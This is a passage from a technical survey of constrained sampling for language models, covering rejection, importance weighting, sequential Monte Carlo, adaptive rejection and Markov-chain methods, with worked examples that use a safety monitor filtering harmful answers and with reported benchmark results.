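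In the example with the harmful opening, a predictor that estimates the probability of passing after that opening as 0.1 instead of 0.01 would raise the share of harmful answers from 0.11% to 1.1%, even though the total variation distance would be only about 0.01.

Both bounds describe the worst case, and errors that vary at random can have less effect. In the test with eight simulated continuations, the largest absolute error was 0.565, too large for the bound to apply, yet the measured distance was only 0.018. This is probably because the errors differ in direction with each new set of simulations and so partly cancel. A trained network makes the same error every time it is given the same prefix.

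### A predictor that is one step late

A predictor can also fail because its estimate reflects a bad token only after the next token is added. Suppose its estimate for hx is always V(h), the correct value for the prefix before x. All candidates for x then get the same estimate, which cancels when the system rescales the probabilities, so reweighting has no effect. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the model generates random binary digits, but each digit in the target distribution is a 1 in 73% of cases. The late estimate is never off by more than a factor of two, yet the sampler generates 1s only half the time.

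They also constructed a pass/fail task that causes trained networks to make this error. In one version, the model writes eight blocks of four binary digits. It chooses the first three digits of each block at random, and the fourth is 1 if those three contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A response passes if the fourth digit of every block is 0. The third digit therefore settles whether a block passes, but predicting the result at that point requires working out whether the number of 1s is odd. Neural networks are slow to learn such parity rules, but can easily check whether the fourth digit is 0.

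A network that has learned only the easy part gives both choices of the third digit the same estimate. The sampler picks the wrong one half the time and then reaches a dead end. It gets through all eight blocks with probability 1/256, which is also the base model's chance of writing a passing response without any predictor. When Rohatgi and colleagues trained networks on a version with blocks of five, the networks learned the last digit of each block much sooner than the one before it. Their own sampler can still use the late signal because it sometimes goes back a token.

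Safety monitors that score only the harm visible so far also detect it late, so replacing V with their score would do little to correct the choice of opening. A better predictor would need to be trained to predict the final verdict, as in FUDGE.

### Predictors whose errors do not build up

Errors do not grow with length if the predictor is consistent, meaning that its estimate at every prefix equals the average of its estimates after the next token:

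V̂(h) = Σ p(x|h) · V̂(hx),

where V̂ is the estimate of V. The true V satisfies this equation, and so does the exact value function for any other outcome rule, including one that gives responses scores between 0 and 1. With a consistent predictor, the estimates cancel along the response just as the true values do. The system then samples exactly from the target for the predictor's own rule, and the only remaining question is how far that rule is from the monitor's.

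Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is then at most √(2 log κ), whatever the response's length. For estimates within 10% of V, this bound is 0.44. Applying Hoeffding's lemma once to the whole response gives a tighter bound of ½ log κ, or about 0.05. The predictor in the three-letter example is not consistent, because after a prefix that ends in b, its estimate is exact but the average of its estimates after the next letter is 5% higher. This mismatch recurs at every letter.

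Ordinary regression and classifier training do not enforce consistency. The hidden Markov models do not provide it either, because their pass probabilities satisfy the equation with their own next-token probabilities instead of the base model's.

One way to guarantee consistency is to train a second language model, with next-token probabilities r(x|h), and define the estimates by

V̂(hx) = V̂(h) · r(x|h) / p(x|h).

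Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this explains why earlier work found that such implicit predictors guide generation better than ones that output V̂ directly, though they may be harder to learn. Reweighting the base model by these estimates gives exactly r(x|h), so the system can sample from the second model instead.

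## Correcting the samples with importance weights and sequential Monte Carlo

A system can also keep local rejection and correct for its distortion afterwards. It generates several responses, gives each a weight that offsets the distortion, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The weights depend only on the allowed masses along each response, so the system doesn't need to predict V. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the same weights while the model is still writing, so the system can abandon unpromising responses early.

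### The weight of a response

An importance weight is the probability a response should have, divided by the probability it actually has. For local rejection, this ratio is P*(y)/Q(y) = ∏ A(h)/V0. Since V0 is the same for every response, the system can leave it out and use

w(y) = ∏ A(h),

where the product runs over the prefixes at which the system drew a token of y. In the two-letter example where the monitor flags AA, the weights restore equal shares:

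| Response | Probability under Q | Weight | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| BA | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

For every passing response y, the product Q(y) · w(y) equals P(y), the base model's probability of y. The products therefore add up to V0, which is 3/4 here. This sum is also the average weight of a response drawn from Q. A response that runs into a dead end gets a weight of zero, and the average is still V0.

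The correction can change which first letter is more common. In an example from Lipkin and colleagues, the model writes two letters and starts with "a" 90% of the time. The monitor flags 99% of what follows an "a" but only 1% of what follows a "b". Local rejection still starts with "a" 90% of the time. Weighting responses that start with "a" by 0.01 and those that start with "b" by 0.99 reduces the share starting with "a" to 8.3%, which matches the target distribution.

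### Why one response is not enough

The weights matter only when the system has several responses to compare. If it draws a single response, AB, it has nothing else to choose, whatever the weight. The table shows how often the system ends up choosing AB in the two-letter example, and how often it ends up choosing a harmful response in the earlier example, where the base model starts a harmful answer 10% of the time and the monitor flags 99% of that answer's wordings.

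| Responses drawn | Final choice is AB | Final choice is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 37.3% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.12% |
| Target distribution | 33.3% | 0.11% |

In the harmful-answer example, sampling a second response removes most of the error. The system then rarely returns a harmful answer unless both responses are harmful, which happens 1% of the time.

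### Uneven weights on long text

Long responses need more samples because a few of them can end up with most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals the number of responses when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one response dominates. Suppose the allowed mass at each token is either 1 or 0.9, with equal chance and independently of the other tokens. For a large number of responses, the effective sample size is about 25% of that number at 500 tokens, 6% at 1,000 and 0.4% at 2,000.

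The problem is that the chance of a flag varies between responses, not that flags are frequent. In the earlier example, every token of a 500-token response has the same 1% chance of a flag, so all the weights are equal.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(P*‖Q). As a rough guide, a divergence of 1 requires about three samples, 5 about 150, and 10 about 22,000. The divergence usually grows as the text gets longer, so plain importance weighting soon becomes impractical.

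### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

Much of the information in the weights is available before the responses are complete. Lew and colleagues used it to steer language models with sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that statisticians had long used for other problems. The system keeps N partial responses, called particles, which all start as the empty prefix with weight 1. It then repeats three steps, given here in the form that Loula and colleagues use:

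1. Extend: the system adds one token to each unfinished particle by local rejection.
2. Reweight: it multiplies the particle's weight by A(h), where h is the prefix before the new token.
3. Resample: it draws N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Heavy particles may be copied several times, while light ones may disappear. Every new particle gets the average of the old weights.

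Finished particles gain no more tokens but still take part in resampling. When all particles are finished, the system draws one with probability proportional to its final weight and returns it.

Resampling adds randomness of its own, so systems usually skip it while the weights are fairly even. Loula and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as N/3.

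Suppose six of eight particles have started a harmful answer and the other two have started a harmless one. At each of the next ten tokens, the monitor allows 63% of the probability in the harmful answer and all of it in the harmless one. After six tokens, each harmful particle has a weight of 0.063 and the effective sample size is 2.8, above the threshold of 2.7. After seven tokens, the weight is 0.039 and the effective sample size is 2.5, so the system resamples. The two harmless particles now have 89% of the total weight, so on average they supply about seven of the eight new particles. Copies of the same particle start from the same text but continue independently.

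Without resampling, the system would have finished all six harmful responses, even though together they would have had only 3% of the weight in the final draw. Resampling uses that computation on prefixes that are more likely to be useful.

Lew and colleagues tried the method on their rule against words of more than five letters. Masking had led the model to write "mortg", but with sequential Monte Carlo it continued "The Fed says" with "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

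Beam search, an older method, also extends several partial responses in parallel, but it keeps the most probable ones. With a large beam, it favours very short responses because the probability of long ones is spread over many variants. In the same example, it returned the completion "no", which the base model would generate about once in 125,000 attempts. Sequential Monte Carlo does not have this bias because it approximates the target distribution instead of searching for the most probable response.

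### What is exact and what is approximate

The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of V0 for any number of particles, with or without resampling, although the estimate from a single run can be far off. The returned response follows the target distribution only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

The two-letter example with two full responses shows where the error comes from. Call the average weight in a run V̂.

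| Responses in the run | Probability | V̂ | Chance that the run returns AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both AB | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One AB | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| No AB | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

The average of V̂ is 3/4, the correct value. Weighting each run by its V̂ also gives AB its target share of 1/3. But a user sees one output from one run, and every run counts equally. Runs in which both responses are AB have a low V̂ but still return AB, so AB appears 5/12 of the time. Using more particles reduces this error because V̂ varies less between runs.

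The variation in V̂ also gives a bound on the error. The average of log V̂ is never above log V0, and Lew and colleagues point out that the gap between them is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the output from the target. In the example, the gap is 0.029 and the actual divergence is 0.015.

V0 is usually unknown, but Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) derive an upper bound on log V0 in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They run the algorithm with an exact sample from the target as one of the particles, and make sure that at least one copy of it survives each resampling. The average of log V̂ over such runs is never below log V0. If it is close to the average over ordinary runs, the output must be close to the target. For a safety monitor, restart sampling can provide the exact samples, as long as V0 is not too small.

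### Twist functions

With the weights described so far, a particle loses weight only when the monitor flags some of its possible next tokens. A twist function ψ(h) can change the weight earlier. It is an estimate of how promising a prefix is, and the ideal twist is V(h). If the system draws the next token x from any distribution q(x|h), Zhao and colleagues multiply the weight by

p(x|h)/q(x|h) · ψ(hx)/ψ(h).

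At the last token, the verdict on the full response, 1 or 0, replaces ψ(hx). Local rejection is the special case where ψ is 1 for every prefix that has passed and q is p(x|h)/A(h), so the factor is A(h). If ψ equals V and tokens are drawn in proportion to p(x|h) · V(hx), every factor is 1, so all particles have equal weights and even one particle gives an exact sample.

Multiplying the factors along a response cancels every ψ except the one for the empty prefix, which is the same for all particles. So neither the total correction nor the limit depends on the twist. This requires only that ψ be positive wherever V is. The twist does affect which particles survive intermediate resampling, and therefore how many particles the system needs.

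Suppose the base model starts with "a" or "b" equally often, and every response passes the filter. A bad twist gives ψ = 0.01 after an "a" and 1 after a "b", and the system resamples after the first letter. With ten particles, about 88% of runs have no surviving particle that starts with "a". When one survives, a later factor of 1/0.01 makes it 100 times as heavy as the others, so the run almost always returns it. About 11% of outputs therefore start with "a" instead of 50%. With 1,000 particles, around ten that start with "a" survive, and together they have about half the total weight.

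For the same reason, sequential Monte Carlo can use the imperfect predictors from the previous section. If a system uses their estimates as the twist and tracks the weights, the errors that would otherwise build up over a response only increase the number of particles it needs.

Zhao and colleagues trained twists for a toxicity classifier, using a 33-million-parameter base model that wrote children's stories. They wanted to find rare toxic outputs, so a story passed if the classifier labeled it toxic, the reverse of a safety filter. When the classifier had to assign a story more than a 99% probability of being toxic, restart sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

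Importance weighting of ordinary samples generally yielded no passing stories. Resampling with the learned twist did yield them and came close to the target, but only with many particles. When the system also used the twist to choose tokens, it needed orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no visible difference, because choosing tokens with the twist had already brought the samples close to the target.

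How the researchers trained the twist also mattered. Their contrastive method raises ψ on prefixes of responses from the target and lowers it on prefixes that are already likely under the current twist. In a version of the task that weighted stories by their probability of being toxic, the divergence from the target to the twisted model was 1.07 with this method and 2.00 with FUDGE's training method. By the exponential rule, the first would need about three samples and the second about seven. The model was very small and the texts were short, so these results show that the method can work with a neural classifier, but not how much computation it would need in a large system.

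### Estimating the allowed mass from rejections

The weights require A(h), but a neural monitor is too slow to check the whole vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues therefore estimate A(h) from the tokens the system rejects anyway.

The weights can use an estimate of the allowed mass instead of its exact value, as long as the estimate has the correct mean given the text so far. The average weight is then still V0, and the output still approaches the target as the number of particles grows. The obvious estimate, one divided by the number of draws, is too high on average. When the allowed mass is 0.3, its mean is 0.52.

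For the simplest correct estimate, the system keeps drawing until it has accepted a second token. It uses the first accepted token in the response and the second only for the estimate, which is 1/(n + 1), where n is the total number of rejections.

Lipkin and colleagues' main method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, never draws the same rejected token twice. This saves checks but makes rejections less frequent, so the estimate must also account for the probability removed:

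Â(h) = (1 − probability rejected before the first acceptance) / (n + 1).

Again, n counts the rejections before both acceptances. The formula can be checked by hand when there is one flagged token with probability 0.7 and one allowed token with probability 0.3:

| Order of draws | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, allowed | 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09 | 1 |
| Allowed, flagged, allowed | 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21 | 1/2 |
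| Flagged, allowed, allowed | 0.7 | 0.3/2 = 0.15 |

After a rejection, only the allowed token is left, so the system draws it with certainty. The average estimate is 0.09 · 1 + 0.21 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.15 = 0.3, as required.

The estimates are noisy, which makes the weights more uneven. In this example their standard deviation is 0.26, almost as large as the mean. More acceptances would reduce the noise, but Lipkin and colleagues found that two work well in practice. Where the monitor allows every token, the estimate is always 1, so ordinary text adds no noise.

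The number of checks depends on how the flagged probability is distributed. Suppose the allowed mass is 0.01. If one flagged token has the remaining 0.99, the system needs about three checks on average. If 1,000 flagged tokens share that 0.99 equally, the system needs about 174. In a test where the researchers could also compute A(h) exactly, the method typically checked only two or three tokens per step.

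Two extensions would help when the monitor is slow. The system can randomly order the candidate tokens in advance and check several at once, because it never needs a rejected token again. Once the rejected tokens account for more than a chosen share of the probability, it can also limit itself to one more draw and set the particle's weight to zero if the monitor flags that token too. This limit avoids many checks on particles that resampling would probably have removed anyway.

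### Accuracy and running time

Lipkin and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model. The table compares local rejection, sequential Monte Carlo with five particles, and a simple alternative that generates ten unfiltered responses, discards those that fail, and picks one of the rest. Times are in seconds per example.

| Task | Local rejection | Five particles | Ten full responses |
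|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 56.9%, 1.07 s | 60.8%, 5.33 s | 60.0%, 2.76 s |
| JSON documents | 78.1%, 3.78 s | 90.3%, 10.51 s | 84.5%, 6.24 s |
| Formal planning goals | 18.0%, 0.77 s | 52.8%, 2.62 s | 20.5%, 4.55 s |
| Drug-like molecules (score from 0 to 1) | 0.568, 0.58 s | 0.568, 1.52 s | 0.539, 1.96 s |
| Text patterns | 99.3%, 0.13 s | 99.0%, 0.36 s | 78.1%, 0.28 s |

Sampling with five particles took 2.6 to 5 times as long as local rejection. It improved accuracy on the first three tasks and left it about the same on the other two, where the checker accepts a prefix only if it has a valid continuation. On the text patterns, full masking took 6.91 seconds per example, about 50 times as long as local rejection without repeated draws.

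The last column matters for judging the method because any passing response from the unfiltered model is an exact sample from the target. On the database queries, this simple approach was as accurate as sequential Monte Carlo, within the margin of error, and took half the time. Particles helped most on the planning goals, where the base model alone was right only 3.2% of the time. The checker for that task also simulated a known correct plan, so passing it was strong evidence that the answer was right, whereas passing a safety monitor doesn't indicate quality.

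Another baseline draws tokens from the base model, drops any particle the monitor flags, and copies the survivors. It needs only one check per token and targets the same distribution. With ten particles, it scored 86.6% on JSON and 47.9% on planning goals. Local rejection with weights scored higher on both with five particles. The baseline scored only 79.6% on the text patterns. Local rejection is therefore still useful for proposing tokens, provided that the system corrects for it.

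Loula and colleagues measured how much each part of the algorithm contributed, using ten particles and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a fast grammar check on each candidate token and a slower check, such as simulating a plan, only on the particles.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules (score) | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with a grammar | 8.6% | 0.189 | 55.9% |
| With weights | 8.3% | 0.228 | 59.7% |
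| With weights and resampling | 40.1% | 0.205 | 59.6% |
| With weights and the slow check | 25.7% | 0.404 | 61.8% |
| With weights, the slow check and resampling | 41.9% | 0.577 | 62.0% |

The weights alone improved two of the three tasks by about four points, or 0.04 on the molecule score. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that the distortion may be milder in such tasks than in ordinary prose. The slow check and the resampling had larger effects on planning goals and molecules.

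With only the grammar check, 50 particles reached 59.5% accuracy on the planning goals with resampling and 6.9% without it. Both versions approach the same distribution as particles are added, so at least one must still have been far from it, but it is hard to tell which. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the samples are close to the target. Loula and colleagues also estimated the divergence from the target directly, on one typical problem per task. In all four tasks, including one in data science, the samples were significantly closer to the target with weights than without.

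Using more particles improved accuracy only on some tasks. With the full method, going from 5 to 50 particles raised accuracy on planning goals from 31.9% to 61.1%, but accuracy on database queries stayed at about 62%. The slow checks added at most about 31 milliseconds per token.

Dang and colleagues tested whether better token proposals can replace extra particles. They combined their look-ahead mask with estimates of V from a hidden Markov model. The table shows accuracy on function calls in JSON.

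| Particles | Masking proposals | Proposals with the hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| 8 | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.6% |

Four particles with the better proposals outperformed sixteen with masking. Part of the difference comes from the length limit, because extra particles hardly reduced the number of unfinished outputs. With masking, going from four to sixteen particles raised the share of valid JSON by only 0.14 percentage points.

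The better proposals take longer per token. This version took 10.2 times as long as unconstrained generation, whereas masking adds little time. A smaller hidden Markov model took 3.11 times as long and was almost as accurate with sixteen particles, at 71.5%. On the database queries, a single response with the better proposals was right 56.2% of the time, 3.6 points less than with plain masking. The better proposals outperformed masking only when used with several particles and weights.

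### Using particles with a safety monitor

Using N particles requires generating and checking about N times as much text. Running them in parallel on one graphics processor saves time, and Lew and colleagues save computation by storing the model's internal results for each prefix so that copies of a particle can share them. But most requests never trigger a flag, and the extra particles have no benefit for those.

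A system could avoid most of this computation by first generating one ordinary response and running the particle method from scratch only if the monitor flags it. Responses that pass on the first attempt already follow the target distribution, so the total error is 1 − V0 times the error of the particle method. This total is small when flags are rare. The system must discard the entire flagged response, because keeping its prefix would reintroduce the distortion.

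Restarting may take less computation than using particles, even for flagged requests. In the example where 10% of answers are harmful, restart sampling is exact and needs 1.11 attempts on average, while ten particles still leave a small error. Particles are more useful when flags are spread over a long response, because restarting would then take many attempts.

Particles help little when almost all of them make the same early mistake. Suppose the base model starts a harmful answer 99% of the time, and the monitor again flags 99% of the wordings, but only after the opening. Half of the responses under the target would be harmful. With eight particles, all eight start a harmful answer in 92% of runs. Their weights then all fall, and there is no safe answer for resampling to copy. Overall, about 93% of the outputs are harmful. An operator can still detect the problem from the average weight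 of about 0.01, and could have the system refuse when the estimate of V0 is very low.

A late signal causes the same difficulty, because every surviving particle may have the same kind of opening by the time the weights change. A full-response monitor gives no signal until the end, so without a twist the method amounts to generating N responses and discarding the failures.

Repeated resampling also makes the particles more alike. Even with equal weights, ten particles resampled at every token all descend from a single earlier particle after fewer than twenty tokens on average. Their early text is then identical, and the system can no longer replace it. Resampling only when the weights are uneven slows this down.

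Lew and colleagues used a resampling scheme that extends each particle in several ways, then reduces the number back to N without keeping two copies of the same particle. Loula and colleagues compared this scheme with ordinary resampling on database queries. It scored 60.7% with five particles extended three ways each, while ordinary resampling scored 62.0% with ten particles. The margins of error overlap, so the comparison does not show whether avoiding duplicates helps or hurts.

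The final draw makes streaming difficult because it selects the user's response only after all particles are finished. The system can release text early only if every remaining particle starts with that text. This happens once the particles share an ancestor, but by then the method can no longer correct that part of the response. If all particles later reach dead ends, the user has already seen the beginning of an answer that the system cannot complete.

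## Going back: restarts, backtracking and Markov chains

When the filter flags text, a system can go back one token, a block of tokens, a random distance, or to the beginning. Melcer and colleagues point out that the three filtering methods they compare differ only in this distance. Going back further gives the system a chance to change an earlier choice that made the flag likely, but it discards more text.

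### Redrawing a block

Suppose a system writes b tokens at a time and redraws the whole block if the monitor flags it. As with redrawn sentences, this is local rejection with each block treated as one long token, so it has the same kind of error. A passing response y has probability

P(y) / ∏ A_b(h),

where A_b(h) is the probability that the next block passes, and the product runs over the prefixes at which a block starts. If one block holds the entire response, the product has a single factor, V0, and the result is exactly P*. Redrawing the block is then restart sampling.

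The five-digit example shows the transition. All strings are equally likely, and a string that starts with 0 must contain only zeros, so 00000 should have probability 1/17. The last column assumes that the system checks only at the end of each block.

| Block length | Probability of 00000 | Digits drawn on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (local rejection) | 50% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 20% | 8.0 |
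| 4 | 11.1% | 8.2 |
| 5 (restart sampling) | 5.9% | 9.4 |

The position of the block boundaries also affects the distribution. Suppose a model writes three letters, each A or B with equal probability, and the monitor flags only AAA. Seven strings pass, so AAB should have probability 1/7. If the system draws two letters and then one, AAB gets 1/4, the same as with local rejection, because the first block never fails. If it draws one letter and then two, AAB gets 1/6. Likewise, redrawing a block of a harmful answer helps most when the block includes the opening that determined the content.

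### Storing rejected prefixes

Restart sampling can draw the same flagged response many times. A system can avoid this by storing flagged prefixes and subtracting their probability from later draws. Let U(h) be the chance that the base model, continuing from h, avoids every stored prefix. At first U is 1 everywhere. When the monitor flags a prefix w, U(w) becomes 0, and U(h) falls at each earlier prefix h by the probability of continuing from h to w. The system then draws the next token with probability

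p(x|h) · U(hx) / U(h).

U(h) is never below V(h), since the system can only have stored some of the flagged prefixes.

Parys and colleagues describe two methods that draw a whole response from these probabilities and start over if the monitor flags it. The simpler one, adaptive rejection sampling, stores only the flagged prefix. Both methods are exact for every accepted response, including the first. On each attempt, a passing response y has probability P(y)/U0, where U0 is the value of U at the empty prefix. U0 is the same for all passing responses, so they keep their relative probabilities whatever the system has stored.

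In the two-letter example where the monitor flags AA, the first attempt fails with probability 1/4. Storing AA lowers U(A) to 1/2 and U0 to 3/4. The next attempt starts with A with probability 1/3 and cannot fail.

After each attempt, Parys and colleagues' own method, constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), also stores all the next tokens that the checker would flag at every position along the response, even if the response passes. In one of their examples, the model writes sums such as 1+0+1 and produces the invalid string 0++. Adaptive rejection sampling then removes 0.09 of the probability from future attempts, and CARS removes just over 0.63.

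Park and colleagues' older method, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), uses similar estimates but masks flagged tokens instead of starting over. Every response therefore passes, but the first one follows Q, and later ones approach P* only in the limit. The error arises at prefixes ASAp hasn't visited before. It gives such a prefix an estimate of 1 and then masks the flagged tokens, so the prefix keeps a share 1 − A(h) of its probability that it should lose. With CARS, the prefix loses that share because the attempt fails with probability 1 − A(h).

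In the two-letter example, ASAp corrects its estimate for A only after it has produced a response that starts with A. Its n-th response is therefore AB with probability

1/3 + (1/6) · (1/2)^(n−1),

which is 50% for the first response, 41.7% for the second and 37.5% for the third. A user who asks for one response gets no correction at all.

Later papers disagree about whether ASAp is exact because they describe different algorithms. Melcer and colleagues describe it as restarting after every flag and accepting the first response that passes. They correctly call this procedure exact, since it is adaptive rejection sampling, and it produced the "exact sampling" results in their code experiment. Parys and colleagues describe the original version and correctly call it approximate.

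Park and colleagues found that the original version of ASAp can converge slowly. They drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, and on some problems the divergence from the target distribution barely fell. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 for plain masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, 69 of its samples were correct, compared with 363 for masking.

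Parys and colleagues compared the exact methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many responses the model had to generate to get 100 valid new molecules, and how many it had to generate per question when writing database queries.

| Method | Responses per 100 molecules | Responses per query | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart sampling | 793 | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| Adaptive rejection sampling | 220 | 1.39 | 57.4% |
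| CARS | 183 | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Masking | 100 | 1.00 | 52.5% |

CARS also made some harder tasks feasible. It needed about 440 attempts to generate 100 valid XML files for testing software, while restart sampling and adaptive rejection sampling each produced fewer than 100 in 2,000 attempts. In one setting with database test files, however, no exact method reached 100 valid files with the Qwen models.

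Storing prefixes helps most when many flagged responses start the same way. Parys and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a certain token at position 20, where each failed attempt rules out only one of a huge number of possible beginnings. Harmful prose poses the same problem, since storing one of 1,000 equally likely wordings of a harmful answer removes only a thousandth of the answer's probability. CARS also needs a checker that can quickly assess the whole vocabulary, which a neural monitor cannot do. The system can skip this check wherever it takes too long and remain exact, but if it always skips the check, CARS is just adaptive rejection sampling. And because the probabilities depend on the prompt, the stored values can't be reused for the next user's request.

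### Choosing how far to go back

Starting over discards a lot of good text when the flag comes late. Melcer and colleagues' approximately aligned decoding keeps some of that text, using the acceptance test from speculative decoding. When a prefix is flagged, the system stores it and updates the token probabilities. It then treats the existing text as a draft from the old probabilities and tests each token in order, starting with the first. It keeps a token with probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one, capped at 1. At the first token that fails, it deletes that token and everything after it, draws a replacement and continues from there.

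Multiplying these ratios cancels most of the terms. The first k tokens, which form the prefix h, all survive with probability

U′(h)/U(h) · U0/U′0.

In the two-letter example, the system keeps the first A of a flagged AA with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 and otherwise changes it to B. AB then has probability 1/4 + 1/4 · 2/3 = 5/12, halfway between the 1/2 from local rejection and the target of 1/3.

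The method is approximate because it runs the test only after a flag. If the model writes AB directly, there is no flag and the test doesn't run, so the first A keeps its excess probability. An exact version would also have to test text that hasn't led to a flag, but that requires knowing which other continuations of that text the monitor would flag.

In the simulation with three letters, when AAA and AAC were flagged, this method had a KL divergence of 0.0157, compared with 0.0429 for local rejection. On the code tasks where filtering changed an output, the 15-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% with this method, 26.1% with exact sampling and 22.1% with local rejection. This method ran the model 1.08 times per token kept, compared with 1.56 for exact sampling.

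The difference in computation was much larger on the banned-letter prompts, where a flag could come every few words. Approximately aligned decoding needed 4.2 model runs per token kept, while the restarting version of ASAp needed 321. The figure of 321 understates the computation needed for a complete answer, because Melcer and colleagues stopped each attempt after 2,000 runs.

The banned-letter task suits the method because a banned word is often almost certain once the model has written the words before it. If a flagged token had 99% of the probability after h, storing it lowers U(h) to 0.01, so the system will almost certainly go back further than h. Storing a flagged sentence that had many alternatives lowers U(h) much less.

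Suppose the model that starts a harmful answer 10% of the time has 1,000 equally likely wordings for that answer, and the monitor flags 990 of them. The harmful opening survives each flag with a probability of about 99.9%. The system needs about 90 flags on average to find a wording that passes, usually without going back to the opening. It returns a harmful answer about 9.2% of the time, compared with 10% for local rejection and 0.11% for the target distribution. Good results on banned letters are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform with a safety monitor.

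### A walk that can go back at any step

Rohatgi and colleagues let the system delete tokens even when the monitor has flagged nothing. Their method, VGB, is a random walk on the tree of prefixes. It uses V̂, an estimate of the future pass probability V, and gives each possible move from a prefix h a weight:

- adding the token x has weight p(x|h) · V̂(hx)
- deleting the last token has weight V̂(h)

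At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise makes a move sampled in proportion to these weights. At the empty prefix it can only add a token, and at a complete response it can only delete one.

The earlier section on predictors showed that small errors in V̂ can build up when a system only moves forward. Here they cancel. Let P(h) be the probability that the base model writes h, and let Z(h) be the sum of the weights at h. Suppose the walk visits each prefix with a frequency proportional to P(h) · Z(h). Then it adds x to h with a frequency proportional to

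P(h) · p(x|h) · V̂(hx) = P(hx) · V̂(hx),

and it deletes x from hx equally often. Since the two flows balance, the visiting frequencies stay the same over time. At a complete response y, the only move is to delete the last token, so Z(y) = V̂(y), and the frequency is proportional to P(y) · V̂(y). If the system uses the monitor's verdict, 1 or 0, as V̂(y), the complete responses follow P*. Errors at shorter prefixes affect how quickly the walk gets there, but not the ratios between complete responses.

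The walk is slow. With exact values of V, it is equally likely to add or delete a token at every prefix in the middle of a response, so it needs about n² steps to converge for responses of n tokens. It then spends only about 1/(2n) of its time on complete responses. A system that stops the walk at a fixed time must therefore repeat it about n times to end on a complete response, for a total of about n³ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove similar bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for estimates within a constant factor of V. They add that making the walk stay longer at complete responses reduces the total to about n².

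For a 500-token output, n² is 250,000. Restart sampling generates at most 500/V0 tokens on average, so even ignoring constant factors, the walk would be faster only if V0 were below about 0.2%.

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues save time by stopping at the first complete response, which they note can bias the result. In the two-letter example, suppose V̂ is 1 for every unflagged prefix. Ignoring the steps where the walk stays in place, after an A it goes on to AB with probability 1/3 and back with probability 2/3. After a B, it is equally likely to complete the response or go back. The first complete response is therefore AB in 40% of runs, compared with 33.3% under the target. With exact values of V, stopping early would cause no error in this example.

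A trained predictor is rarely within a constant factor of V at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for estimates whose ratio to V, and the inverse of that ratio, are both close to 1 on average over responses from the target. After a number of steps that grows as n⁵, the walk produces most target responses with a probability that is too low by at most a factor of order n.

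They compared the walk with token-by-token reweighting, using the same trained predictors for both:

- On random strings of a, b and c in which no c may appear, the walk's divergence from the target was lower, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.
- On the task with parity rules, where the predictor's signal comes late, the walk found a passing response in less time.
- When completing unusual bracket strings, the walk was closer to the target once the predictor had some training, and it needed fewer queries than restart sampling.
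- When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths fell from 92.2 to 69.8. The mix of data types and the share of distinct test cases were about the same for both methods.

A final experiment used no trained predictor. A model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e", and V̂ was simply α raised to the number of tokens left, or 0 for a flagged prefix. With this choice, the walk deletes a token with probability

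α / (α + A(h)),

again ignoring the steps where it stays in place. It is therefore more likely to go back when the monitor forbids most of what the model would write next. Over a broad range of α, a language model acting as judge found the sentences more coherent than those from local rejection, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities. Most of these improvements required more computation.

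### Revising a finished response

A system can also start from a complete response and revise it repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, do this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to build a random process that settles into a chosen distribution. The system first generates a response y by masking. It then cuts y at a random point and rewrites the rest by masking, which gives a proposal y′. It replaces y with y′ with probability

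min( 1, P(y′) · q(y|y′) / (P(y) · q(y′|y)) ),

where q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. V0 is not needed because it cancels.

If the system always rewrites the whole response, q(y′|y) is Q(y′). The ratio is then w(y′)/w(y), where w is the importance weight from the previous section, the product of the allowed masses. In the harmful-answer example, a harmful response has weight 0.01 and a harmless one has weight 1. The system always accepts a harmless proposal, but it accepts a harmful proposal in place of a harmless response only 1% of the time. The share of harmful answers falls from 10% to 1.1% after one revision, 0.21% after two and 0.12% after three. With a neural monitor, the system would have to estimate the weights from rejected tokens, which would add noise.

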